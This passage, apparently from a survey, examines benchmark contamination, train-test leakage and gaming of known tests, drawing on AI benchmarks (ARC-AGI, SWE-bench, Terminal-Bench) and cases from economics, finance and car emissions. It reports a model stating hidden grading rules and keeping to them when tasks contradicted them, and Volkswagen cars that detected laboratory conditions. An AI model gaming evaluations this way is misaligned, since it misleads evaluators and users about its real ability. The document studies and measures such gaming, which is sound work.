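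The foundation had a rule for systems it tested on the semi-private set, which was to call a score overfit if it differed from the public score by more than 10 points. For a system that solves about half the puzzles, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. These are some of the results from 2024:

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
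| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |

The first system met the foundation's own criterion for overfitting. But Claude and GPT-4o also did better on the public puzzles, and the foundation tested both with a standard prompt that nobody had tuned to their scores. The public puzzles may have been easier, as the foundation later said they generally were, or they may have been in the models' training data. The same cause probably accounts for some of the 15.3 points.

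*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, reports that scores typically drop by 10% to 20% from public to private puzzles. Only 13 of the 66 papers give both scores, and this selective reporting makes such gaps harder to judge.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in 2025, addresses both the repeated scoring and the uneven difficulty. It has 120 semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and another 120 private ones for the final result. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries, and the private scores decided the prizes. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a later entry. One run covers all 240 hidden puzzles, but the team had only its semi-private score when it wrote the paper. If the foundation reuses the private set from year to year, teams can still learn a little about it from the previous year's results, but much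 more slowly than they would from a running leaderboard.

The foundation also tested the puzzles on more than 400 people, then divided the puzzles into public evaluation, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. A gap between an AI system's scores on two sets is then less likely to come from a difference in difficulty, though puzzles that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI systems.

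Smaller gaps are hard to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public evaluation puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Overfitting could explain the difference, but so could the restrictions on data retention in the official run, which Land says lowered accuracy. Chance alone could also explain it, since the 3.2-point gap is well within the margin of error for two sets of 120 puzzles.

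*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that even if nobody leaks the hidden puzzles, a developer can generate and train on so many similar ones that the hidden puzzles are no longer new to the model. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with both earlier benchmarks. Holding back a final set doesn't guard against this, because the extra training raises scores on every set of similar puzzles.

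ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less. The foundation will leave public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released software that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

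The foundation also had researchers write supporting software for AI models using only three of the games, then tested it on others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

A large gap between public and private scores is therefore expected on this benchmark, even from a system that nobody has tuned to the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games and cautions that performance on the hidden games is unknown. Comparing scores on the semi-private and fully private games would be a better way to check for leakage from repeated scoring, because the foundation made both sets to the same specification and official testing exposes only the semi-private games to outside models.

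## Public test questions in a model's training data

Entrants in a contest with a hidden test learn about it only through their scores. Anyone can read a public test, and a developer may unknowingly train a language model on its questions. In the earlier breakdown, the effect of this training is part of *B* − *F*, the response to knowledge of the test.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and test questions can enter the training data at either one. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In *post-training*, developers use worked examples or rewards for success to teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

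### How a published question reaches a model

GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, includes a question about how much Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs. Once the question is online, web crawlers can collect it. People may copy it into code repositories and papers, so a single crawl can collect many copies. Others may translate it, change the ducks to hens for a new set of exercises, or ask an AI model to write thousands of similar problems. Developers can then use any of this material in post-training.

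A model trained on an exact copy of the question can recall the answer. (A system that looks up the answer during the test gets similar help without any training.) The version about hens is a close equivalent, and a model that has seen it may need only to substitute the numbers. *Contamination* covers both exact copies and close equivalents. Training on new problems in the style of GSM8K is *optimisation towards the benchmark*, and it may teach arithmetic in general or only the kind that GSM8K tests. The boundary between contamination and optimisation is blurred, because some of several thousand new problems will probably be equivalents of test questions.

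### A base model that recites the test

The most direct recent evidence of exact copying comes from Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They use "benchleaking" for the presence of a benchmark's own test examples in training data, and "benchmaxxing" for optimisation that doesn't use those examples. Their method takes advantage of a base model's habit of continuing text:

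1. Give the model a few solved examples, followed by one question from the test.
2. Switch off the settings that would normally stop it after its answer, and let it keep writing.
3. Compare what it writes with the rest of the test set, ignoring anything that was already in the prompt.

A base model will normally continue the prompt with more questions in the same format, which is suspicious only if they are real test questions. Some earlier methods gave the model the first half of a test question and checked whether it could write the rest. That evidence is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to infer the second half from the first. Here the prompt contains no part of the question that the model reproduces.

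Qin and colleagues count a match only when the model writes out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the benchmark's own answer in one place. They ignore differences in capitalization and spacing but do not accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that works doesn't count. One match preserved a misspelling from the original, "examble".

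Qin and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96.3% of HumanEval. To measure how much of a score comes from recited questions, they recalculated it with those questions marked wrong but still counted in the total. They call the result an Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average over 20 benchmarks | Recomputed average |
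|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, while the two models at the bottom of the table lose less than 1.5 points each. Even those losses overstate the effect of leakage, because about a third of each comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, where a model given one sentence can often write the other. Qin and colleagues do not count WinoGrande matches as evidence of leakage, but still deduct them from the averages.

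ERNIE's fall to last place also needs care, because the recomputed score gives no credit for a recited question that the model could have answered anyway. Dividing the recomputed score by the share of questions the model did not recite gives its accuracy on those questions alone. These are ERNIE's results on four benchmarks (OpenBookQA covers elementary science and GPQA graduate-level science):

| Benchmark | Recited | Original score | Recomputed score | Accuracy on unrecited questions |
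|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86.5 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 |

By the same calculation, ERNIE would average about 84 over all 20 benchmarks and still lead the other three models. That figure is probably too high, because the questions ERNIE did not recite may also have been in its training data. Its lead clearly disappears only on GPQA, where its accuracy on the unrecited questions is about 50, close to the other models' scores of 48 to 51, although the questions it recited may simply have been easier. ERNIE's true average should lie between 68.6 and 84, which is too wide a range to rank the four models, so its first place is not reliable.

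The method can also miss leaks. In the MMLU runs, the models could write only 256 tokens, enough for perhaps two or three questions, so ERNIE's 6.9% may be an underestimate. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% with the matching solution, because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions from HumanEval. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not prove that the training data is clean. Matches also don't show how the questions got into the data. ERNIE often recited them in the order of the test set, which suggests that it had trained on whole files, but an ordinary web crawl could have picked up those files as easily as someone could have added them deliberately.

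### Hidden grading rules and altered tasks

Qin and colleagues also repeated two earlier studies of models after post-training. One is a non-peer-reviewed report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks by typing commands and hidden tests are used to check whether it succeeded. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the original rule.

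In the repeat, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one possible hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues prompted the models to list the instructions they had received, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6 of 66. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact note range that the hidden test checks for each of the four voices, although the task doesn't mention any ranges.

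An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and each model attempted each task only once. A model might also be able to guess some rules, just as a well-read musician could suggest sensible ranges for four voices. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that had only guessed a rule should drop it when its instructions contradict it. Qin and colleagues do not report repeating the edited tasks.

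The other study, MaxxBench, makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. They think the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on the originals would help settle this, because any drop in its score would have to come from the difficulty.

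### Close equivalents in Olmo 3's training data

Searching for exact copies misses questions that someone has reworded or independently reinvented. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1% of the pre-training data and all the data for later fine-tuning, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They converted the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, found the passages closest to each test question, and used another AI model to check whether they were equivalent.

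Researchers found at least one equivalent in Olmo's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. For example, MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing. Olmo's developers had filtered the data for test questions, but one fine-tuning set still contained exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark.

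Spiesberger and colleagues measured how such text affects scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half of a benchmark's questions, then testing it on both halves. MuSR, in the table below, is a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories. They had found no equivalents of its puzzles in the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
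|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Close equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar text, not equivalent | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

The largest gain is about 22 points, on MuSR. Scores rose just as much on the half of the questions that the model had not trained on, so it wasn't recalling particular answers. It had apparently learned how MuSR puzzles work, but the skill seems to have been narrow, because its score on another benchmark of detective stories did not improve. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects the same kind of improvement on its earlier puzzles.

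The results were different on the other benchmarks. Equivalents of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one version lowered the score by about nine points. Equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks more like a general improvement in short programming tasks.

In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR questions. Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on those questions and 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than a model fine-tuned on clean data. Two Qwen models gained 13 to 15 points on the first half and 10 to 11 on the second.

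The figure of four equivalents per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common, so the experiment doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated. How much the MBPP result matters depends on what people want to learn from the benchmark. A programmer who needs to flatten a list won't care that the model has seen it done before. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that covering all common tasks in training is a legitimate goal, but argue that a score obtained this way is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

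### Why a leaked question may have no effect

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found that a model can completely forget leaked questions. They trained small language models from scratch on data that included questions from seven benchmarks, each repeated between 4 and 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions for comparison.

The effect depended on how much other text the model trained on. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule, recommends about 20 tokens for each of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. At that amount, a model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the clean questions, 65% of those that appeared four times in its training data, and 96% of those that appeared 144 times. A smaller model, with 124 million parameters, trained on all its leaked questions between one and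 two times the recommended amount of text. By seven times the recommended amount, it did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times than on clean ones.

They also tested OLMo-7B, an earlier and much larger member of the Olmo family. Inserting four copies of each question partway through training raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train on more than ten times the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, so a few early copies of a question may not affect their final scores.

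Leaked questions can still give a model an advantage. Forgetting depended on new text, and some of the advantage remained when training repeated the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly through training had more effect than those concentrated near the end, and a popular benchmark is likely to be spread evenly because copies of it are all over the web. Larger models also remember more. With the same amount of text and four copies of each question, the advantage was 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. When questions leak during post-training, little training remains in which the model could forget them.

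*The Contamination Paradox* proposes an explanation that fits both sets of results. How well a model memorises a test depends on its capacity (the number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its overall error in training). The incentive depends on the test's share of the training data. One copy of 10,000 questions takes up about half a million tokens. That is about one in 31,000 of the 15.5 billion tokens that Bordt and colleagues used to train their 774-million-parameter model, and would be one in 30 million of the 15 trillion reported for Llama 3 70B.

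However, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that even a single copy of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, lowered a model's prediction error below the level expected from unlimited training on clean data. More training on fresh text again weakened the effect. The study also found that longer solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than shorter ones. ERNIE's recitation of whole programs therefore suggests that its training data contained many copies of HumanEval, or that HumanEval appeared late in training, but outsiders cannot check this without the data.

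Contamination does not show up clearly in every popular benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models' scores on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Models released before the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, could not have trained on its questions. If later models had, they should score higher on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 results, the later models did score slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues say that modest contamination is still possible. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaked questions from that test could have raised the MATH-500 scores used for comparison.

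### How to detect contamination

Developers who have the training data can look for *text overlap*, usually by checking whether a run of consecutive words from a test question also appears in the data. They can then remove the match or compare scores on matched and unmatched questions. According to Bordt and colleagues, Llama 3's developers used such a comparison to estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 8 and 14 points on two benchmarks, while OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect overall. Outsiders usually can't repeat these checks because they don't have the data. The method also misses translations and most paraphrases, including the program for flattening a list in Olmo 3's data.

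A benchmark's publisher can make copies easier to find by adding a *marker string*, often called a canary, to every file. The string is a long random sequence of characters that should not appear anywhere else. Developers can exclude any document that contains it from their training data. If they don't, outsiders may be able to get the model to reproduce the string. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that reproduces one almost certainly saw it in training. But the string may have come from a page that quotes it without the test questions. Copies of the questions can also lose the marker, and paraphrases normally don't include it, so a model that fails to produce the string may still have been trained on the questions.

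Other methods look for signs that a model was trained on the test questions, such as assigning them an unusually high probability. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which these signs were weak in modern models and small changes of wording could change the result.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three statistical methods on models whose training data was mostly known. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Each had a different weakness:

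- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets closely matched. When they differed in other ways, it could mistake the difference for a sign of training.
- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates artificial text for the comparison. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per set, because the artificial text was too easy to distinguish from the real text. With a much larger collection to learn from, it was right in 23 of 32.
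- *CoDeC* checks whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes a question more predictable. The extra example should help less if the model already knows the dataset. In the same 32 cases, CoDeC called everything contaminated and was right in 16.

The results were no better in a more realistic test on OLMo 2. Its developers had included GSM8K's training questions in post-training, but not its test questions, and had used neither set from MMLU or DROP. Checking both sets from each benchmark on three model sizes gives 18 cases, three of them contaminated. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 9, whereas always answering "not contaminated" would have been right in 15. LLM Dataset Inference also missed known training on MedQA, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues examined. The researchers mostly used default settings,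 so careful tuning might improve these results, but an auditor who doesn't know whether a model is contaminated has no obvious way to tune the methods.

Instead of relying on statistical signs of familiarity, auditors can change the names, numbers or requirements in an existing test, as MaxxBench does, and see whether the score falls. But *Auditing the Audit* (2026) identifies at least five ways such an audit can go wrong without warning, all of which occurred in one case study with ten results. The researchers introduced one of these errors themselves while making repairs and discovered it only afterwards.

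Another option is to write a new set of questions to the same specification as the benchmark, as Recht and colleagues did with their image benchmarks. This removes exact copies but requires many questions, because even with 1,000 in each set, two scores of around 85% can differ by about 3 points through chance alone. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. As with altered questions, it helps to compare the drop in a model's score with the drop for a model that could not have seen the originals.

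The continuation method used on ERNIE gives few false alarms, since a model is unlikely to produce a complete test question and its answer by chance, but it detects only exact copies that the model can still reproduce. It is also best suited to base models, which many developers do not release. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination. It adds that a benchmark that passes an audit may later appear in a web crawl, so a clean result applies only to the models tested.

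### SWE-bench: leaks and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems from twelve Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a change that passes a set of tests. The original discussions and fixes were already public, so a model could train on the answers even if the benchmark itself was not in its training data. In 2024, researchers raised concerns about leaks and the quality of the tests, but SWE-bench Verified remained the most popular benchmark of its kind.

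OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose the problems that models found hardest, the audit doesn't show how common such faults are among the other 362.

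Leaked answers raise scores, while faulty tests lower the scores of systems that solve the problems without them. Faulty tests can also make leaked answers more useful. If a test requires a detail that the problem description never mentions, a system that works out its own correct solution may fail, but one that has memorized the original fix can include the detail and pass. A high score on such problems would then be evidence of leakage rather than skill. Even if the leaked problems were replaced with private ones, tests with the same faults would still fail correct solutions.

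In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type that had been gaining popularity.

Even without leaks or faulty tests, a model could score high on SWE-bench because it was trained on similar tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven public models that other developers had fine-tuned on records of AI agents solving this kind of problem. The fine-tuning had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. Shibaev and colleagues then tested the models on a separate set of programming puzzles and on three other kinds of task from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified.

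If the models had become better programmers in general, most of these scores should have risen too. After fine-tuning, 10 of the 28 scores rose and 18 fell. One model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, rose from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 40.1% at repairing broken functions in Django. Small differences mean little because each model attempted each task only once, and two of the seven sometimes failed to give their answers in the required format. The models also did the new tasks without the software that lets an agent search files and run commands, so they may have become better at using those tools, a real improvement that these tasks could not measure.

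## How people and firms respond to a known test

Developers who fine-tune models on SWE-bench-style tasks are responding to a test they know about. Parents, traders, car makers and banks also respond to tests, and economists studied such responses long before AI benchmarks existed. These responses are the difference *B* − *F* in the earlier breakdown.

### A rule that changes its own cases

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school could use it to choose pupils. But parents who know the school does this can fill an attic with unread books.

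They treat the problem as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. "Contestant" sees the rule and can change features *x* into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by qualifying, and makes the change if the cheapest way to qualify costs less than 2. If Δ(*x*) is what the features become, Jury wants to maximise

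Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))],

where *h*(*x*) is the right answer for the original features. An ordinary classifier learns from *x* but then has to sort Δ(*x*), which depends on the classifier itself.

Suppose a school admits children based on the number of books in their homes, and the suitable children are those whose homes started with more than 100. A place is worth $1,000 to every family, and books cost $20 each. A family will buy at most 49 books, since 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school requires 101 books, families who started with 52 to 100 will buy enough to pass, and the school will wrongly admit their children. If it requires 150, only families who started with at least 101 will meet the requirement, so the school will admit all the suitable children and no others. However, suitable families who started with fewer than 150 will have to buy books just to qualify.

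The higher bar works only because every family is willing to spend the same amount. If richer families value a place at $2,000, they will buy up to 99 books, so those that start with 51 can pass the bar of 150. Raising the bar to 200 would keep out their unsuitable children, but also suitable children from poorer families with 101 to 150 books.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that the cost of a change is an amount that depends only on the new features minus an amount that depends only on the old ones. The books example fits this description. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

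They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can reword a message cheaply but loses money by removing the link it was meant to spread, so a good rule relies more on the link than on the wording. Their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a partly wrong estimate of the spammers' costs. They simulated the gaming using their own model of what spammers would do, so the result is weaker evidence than a trial against real spammers.

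### Gaming and improvement

*Gaming* means raising a test score without improving what the test is supposed to measure. In the model above, every change is gaming by assumption, because the right answer depends only on the original features. Real parents might buy books only to raise the score, or they might also read them to their children. Publishing the rule encourages both responses, and the school sees the same number of books either way. Truong and colleagues note that the theoretical case for transparency depends on which response one expects.

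People are likely to choose whichever way of raising their score takes less effort. If a pupil can gain ten marks by spending 50 hours on reading or five hours on memorising the passages in a published exam, an extra reward for marks will mostly lead to more memorising. The examiner could change this by withholding the passages and telling pupils only that the exam tests reading.

A scoring rule can also have loopholes its designers haven't noticed. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes a contest for software that finds brain tumours in scans and marks where it is unsure. A rule that penalised only healthy tissue labelled as tumour would give a perfect score to software that never reported a tumour. The organisers worked through several such loopholes before the contest opened. Entrants then had an incentive to find more, and the organisers revised the rule for the following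 year. Gal recommends assuming that every evaluation is adversarial.

The only way to tell gaming from improvement is to measure something the people being tested were not aiming at. For a car this could be its fuel use on ordinary roads, and for a language model its score on new questions.

### Secret rules and random ones

If families don't know the school's admission rule, the school can require 101 books and nobody will buy books to meet it. Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rule can stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets in.

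Keeping a rule partly secret can be worse than publishing it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) studies contestants who must estimate an unpublished rule from examples. In Truong and colleagues' summary, secrecy can make the classifier less accurate, particularly if the evaluator doesn't know what the contestants think the rule is. Suppose the school expects families to buy books and secretly requires 150, while the families think it requires 101. A family with 120 books buys none, and the school rejects a suitable child it would have admitted if it had published the requirement.

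Randomness can also discourage gaming, without keeping the rule secret. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers rules that accept people with some probability. The school could announce that the chance of a place rises by two percentage points per book, from zero at 75 books to certainty at 125. If a place is worth $1,000, each extra book adds $20 in expected value. A book also costs $20, so buying one brings no net gain. But the school then makes errors near the boundary. A child from a home with 90 books gets in 30% of the time, and one from a home with 110 is turned away 30% of the time.

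Noise in the measurement can have the same effect. Suppose the school requires a count of 101 books, but its count has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. An extra book then raises the chance of admission by at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. Buying books stops being worthwhile once σ reaches about 20 books, or 40 for families who value a place at $2,000. Braverman and Garg show that if there is enough noise to deter the group with the stronger incentive, neither group manipulates its features and the rule treats the two alike.

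These results apply to a single feature, such as the number of books, and assume that the evaluator knows roughly how hard that feature is to manipulate. They also assume that each contestant gets only one draw. Truong and colleagues compare a random rule to a benchmark whose hidden test set keeps changing, so the same model can get different scores. A developer who can submit many times and advertise the best score would benefit from this variation.

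Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a test that measures several things, where the evaluator hides how much each counts. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and medicine, and each unit earns one point before weighting. If the published weights are equal, a developer who finds coding slightly easier will put everything into coding. Suppose instead that the evaluator announces it will weight the subjects 80–20 or 20–80, with equal probability. Ten units on coding would then earn 8 or 2, while five on each would earn 5 for certain.

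Both plans average 5, so splitting the effort appeals only to a developer who dislikes risk. A developer who doesn't mind risk still puts all the effort into coding if it is slightly easier. The argument also depends on the developer knowing more than the evaluator about which subject is easier, as Truong and colleagues explain. An evaluator who knew which was easier could publish weights that corrected for the difference.

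### When announcing a test works better

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Edward Lazear asked whether police should announce where they will patrol. Suppose there are 100 miles of road and police can patrol ten of them, fining everyone who speeds there. Drivers gain 15 from each mile they speed.

| Fine | Average fine per mile if patrols are secret | Miles without speeding, secret patrols | Miles without speeding, announced patrols |
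|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the fine is 200, drivers who don't know where the police are expect to lose more from speeding than they gain, so secrecy deters speeding everywhere. If the fine is 100, speeding is worth the risk on every mile when patrol locations are secret, but announcing the locations makes drivers slow down there.

In general, if police cover a share *q* of the road and drivers gain *g* per mile by speeding, secret patrols stop speeding on the whole road when the fine exceeds *g*/*q*, which is 150 here. Announced patrols stop it only on the share *q*, but the fine need only exceed *g*, which is 15 here. Announcing is therefore better for any fine between 15 and 150. These thresholds are sharp only because the drivers are identical. If half of them gained just 5 per mile, a fine of 100 with secret patrols would deter that half on the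 whole road, preventing far more speeding than announced patrols on ten miles would.

An exam works in much the same way, with topics in place of miles. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam covers ten. If the ten are secret, a pupil who finds learning easy, or who has a lot to lose, will learn all 100, but a pupil who finds it hard may give up and learn none. That second pupil would learn the ten if the teacher named them. Teaching to the test can therefore be better for struggling pupils, provided they actually learn the ten topics.

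A hidden benchmark encourages developers to prepare broadly only if they care enough about the result. If they don't, naming the topics may get them to prepare for at least those, which could matter a great deal if the topics are the most dangerous failures. Publishing the questions themselves can remove even that benefit, because developers can train on the answers and score well without preparing for the topics.

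Lazear's argument is about behaviour, and the policy that is best for behaviour can make the test a poor measure of what pupils know. A pupil who has learned only the ten announced topics gets the same full marks as one who has learned all 100. On a secret exam, the first pupil would know, on average, one in ten of the topics tested.

### Stock-market predictors after publication

Finance has unusually good data on how tests perform before and after publication. Researchers have published many company characteristics that predicted share returns, such as a low share price relative to the value of the company's assets. Investors can use these predictors by buying shares with higher predicted returns and selling those with lower ones.

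In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 predictors of stock returns. The predictors' returns were 26% lower than in the original studies' data between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower than in the original data after publication.

The first drop, of 26%, happened before most investors could have read the study. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper bound on the effect of fitting chance patterns, because some traders may have seen early drafts. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. When many people buy the favoured shares, the price rises and the later return falls, even though none of them is trying to fool the test. Returns also stayed higher among shares that are risky or hard to trade, as expected if trading had caused the decline.

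Later work casts some doubt on how much publication contributed to the second drop. *Anomalies across the Globe* (Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, 2020) examined 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so publication alone can't fully explain the drop, though trading on the research may have been cheaper in the American market.

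Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, raise a more serious doubt about the effect of publication. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns well in the past. These ratios, which nobody had published, kept about half their predictive power after the original period, as did the published predictors. A large part of the fall may therefore have come from lucky selection, cheaper trading or investors who found the ratios for themselves. The 26% and 58% measure the fall in returns well, but the 32-point difference is better read as a rough upper estimate of the response to publication.

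### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For many years the European Union measured cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a fixed laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle. Manufacturers knew the speeds, temperatures and permitted tolerances in advance. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series of reports by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel use recorded by drivers and company fleets. Emissions on the road were about 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% above it for those sold in 2015.

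Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 120, a fall of 29%. Adding back the gap between official and on-road emissions gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a fall of only 8%. So cars improved, but most of the official reduction didn't occur in real driving.

Manufacturers could lower the official figure without breaking the rules, for example by testing with a fully charged battery and near the warm end of the permitted range. Some of the gap came from real improvements that saved more fuel in the test than on the road. One was a system that stops the engine when the car is stationary, which it was for about a quarter of the test. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, which could make the gap too large or too small in any one year but would not easily explain why it grew so much.

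Volkswagen, by contrast, broke the law. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its diesel cars recognised laboratory conditions and switched to a cleaner mode. On the road, Gal reports, they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the American limit. This doesn't account for the growing carbon dioxide gap, because it concerned a different pollutant.

The EU began replacing the procedure in 2017 with a longer and more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. This made the gap between test and road emissions much smaller, but it then began to grow again. For combustion cars in Germany, the ICCT later estimated a gap of about 8% for 2018 and 14% for 2022. The 2018 figure may have been artificially small, because manufacturers had a reason to report high emissions at first. The EU was going to base later targets on them.

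### Should a bank know how its regulator will test it?

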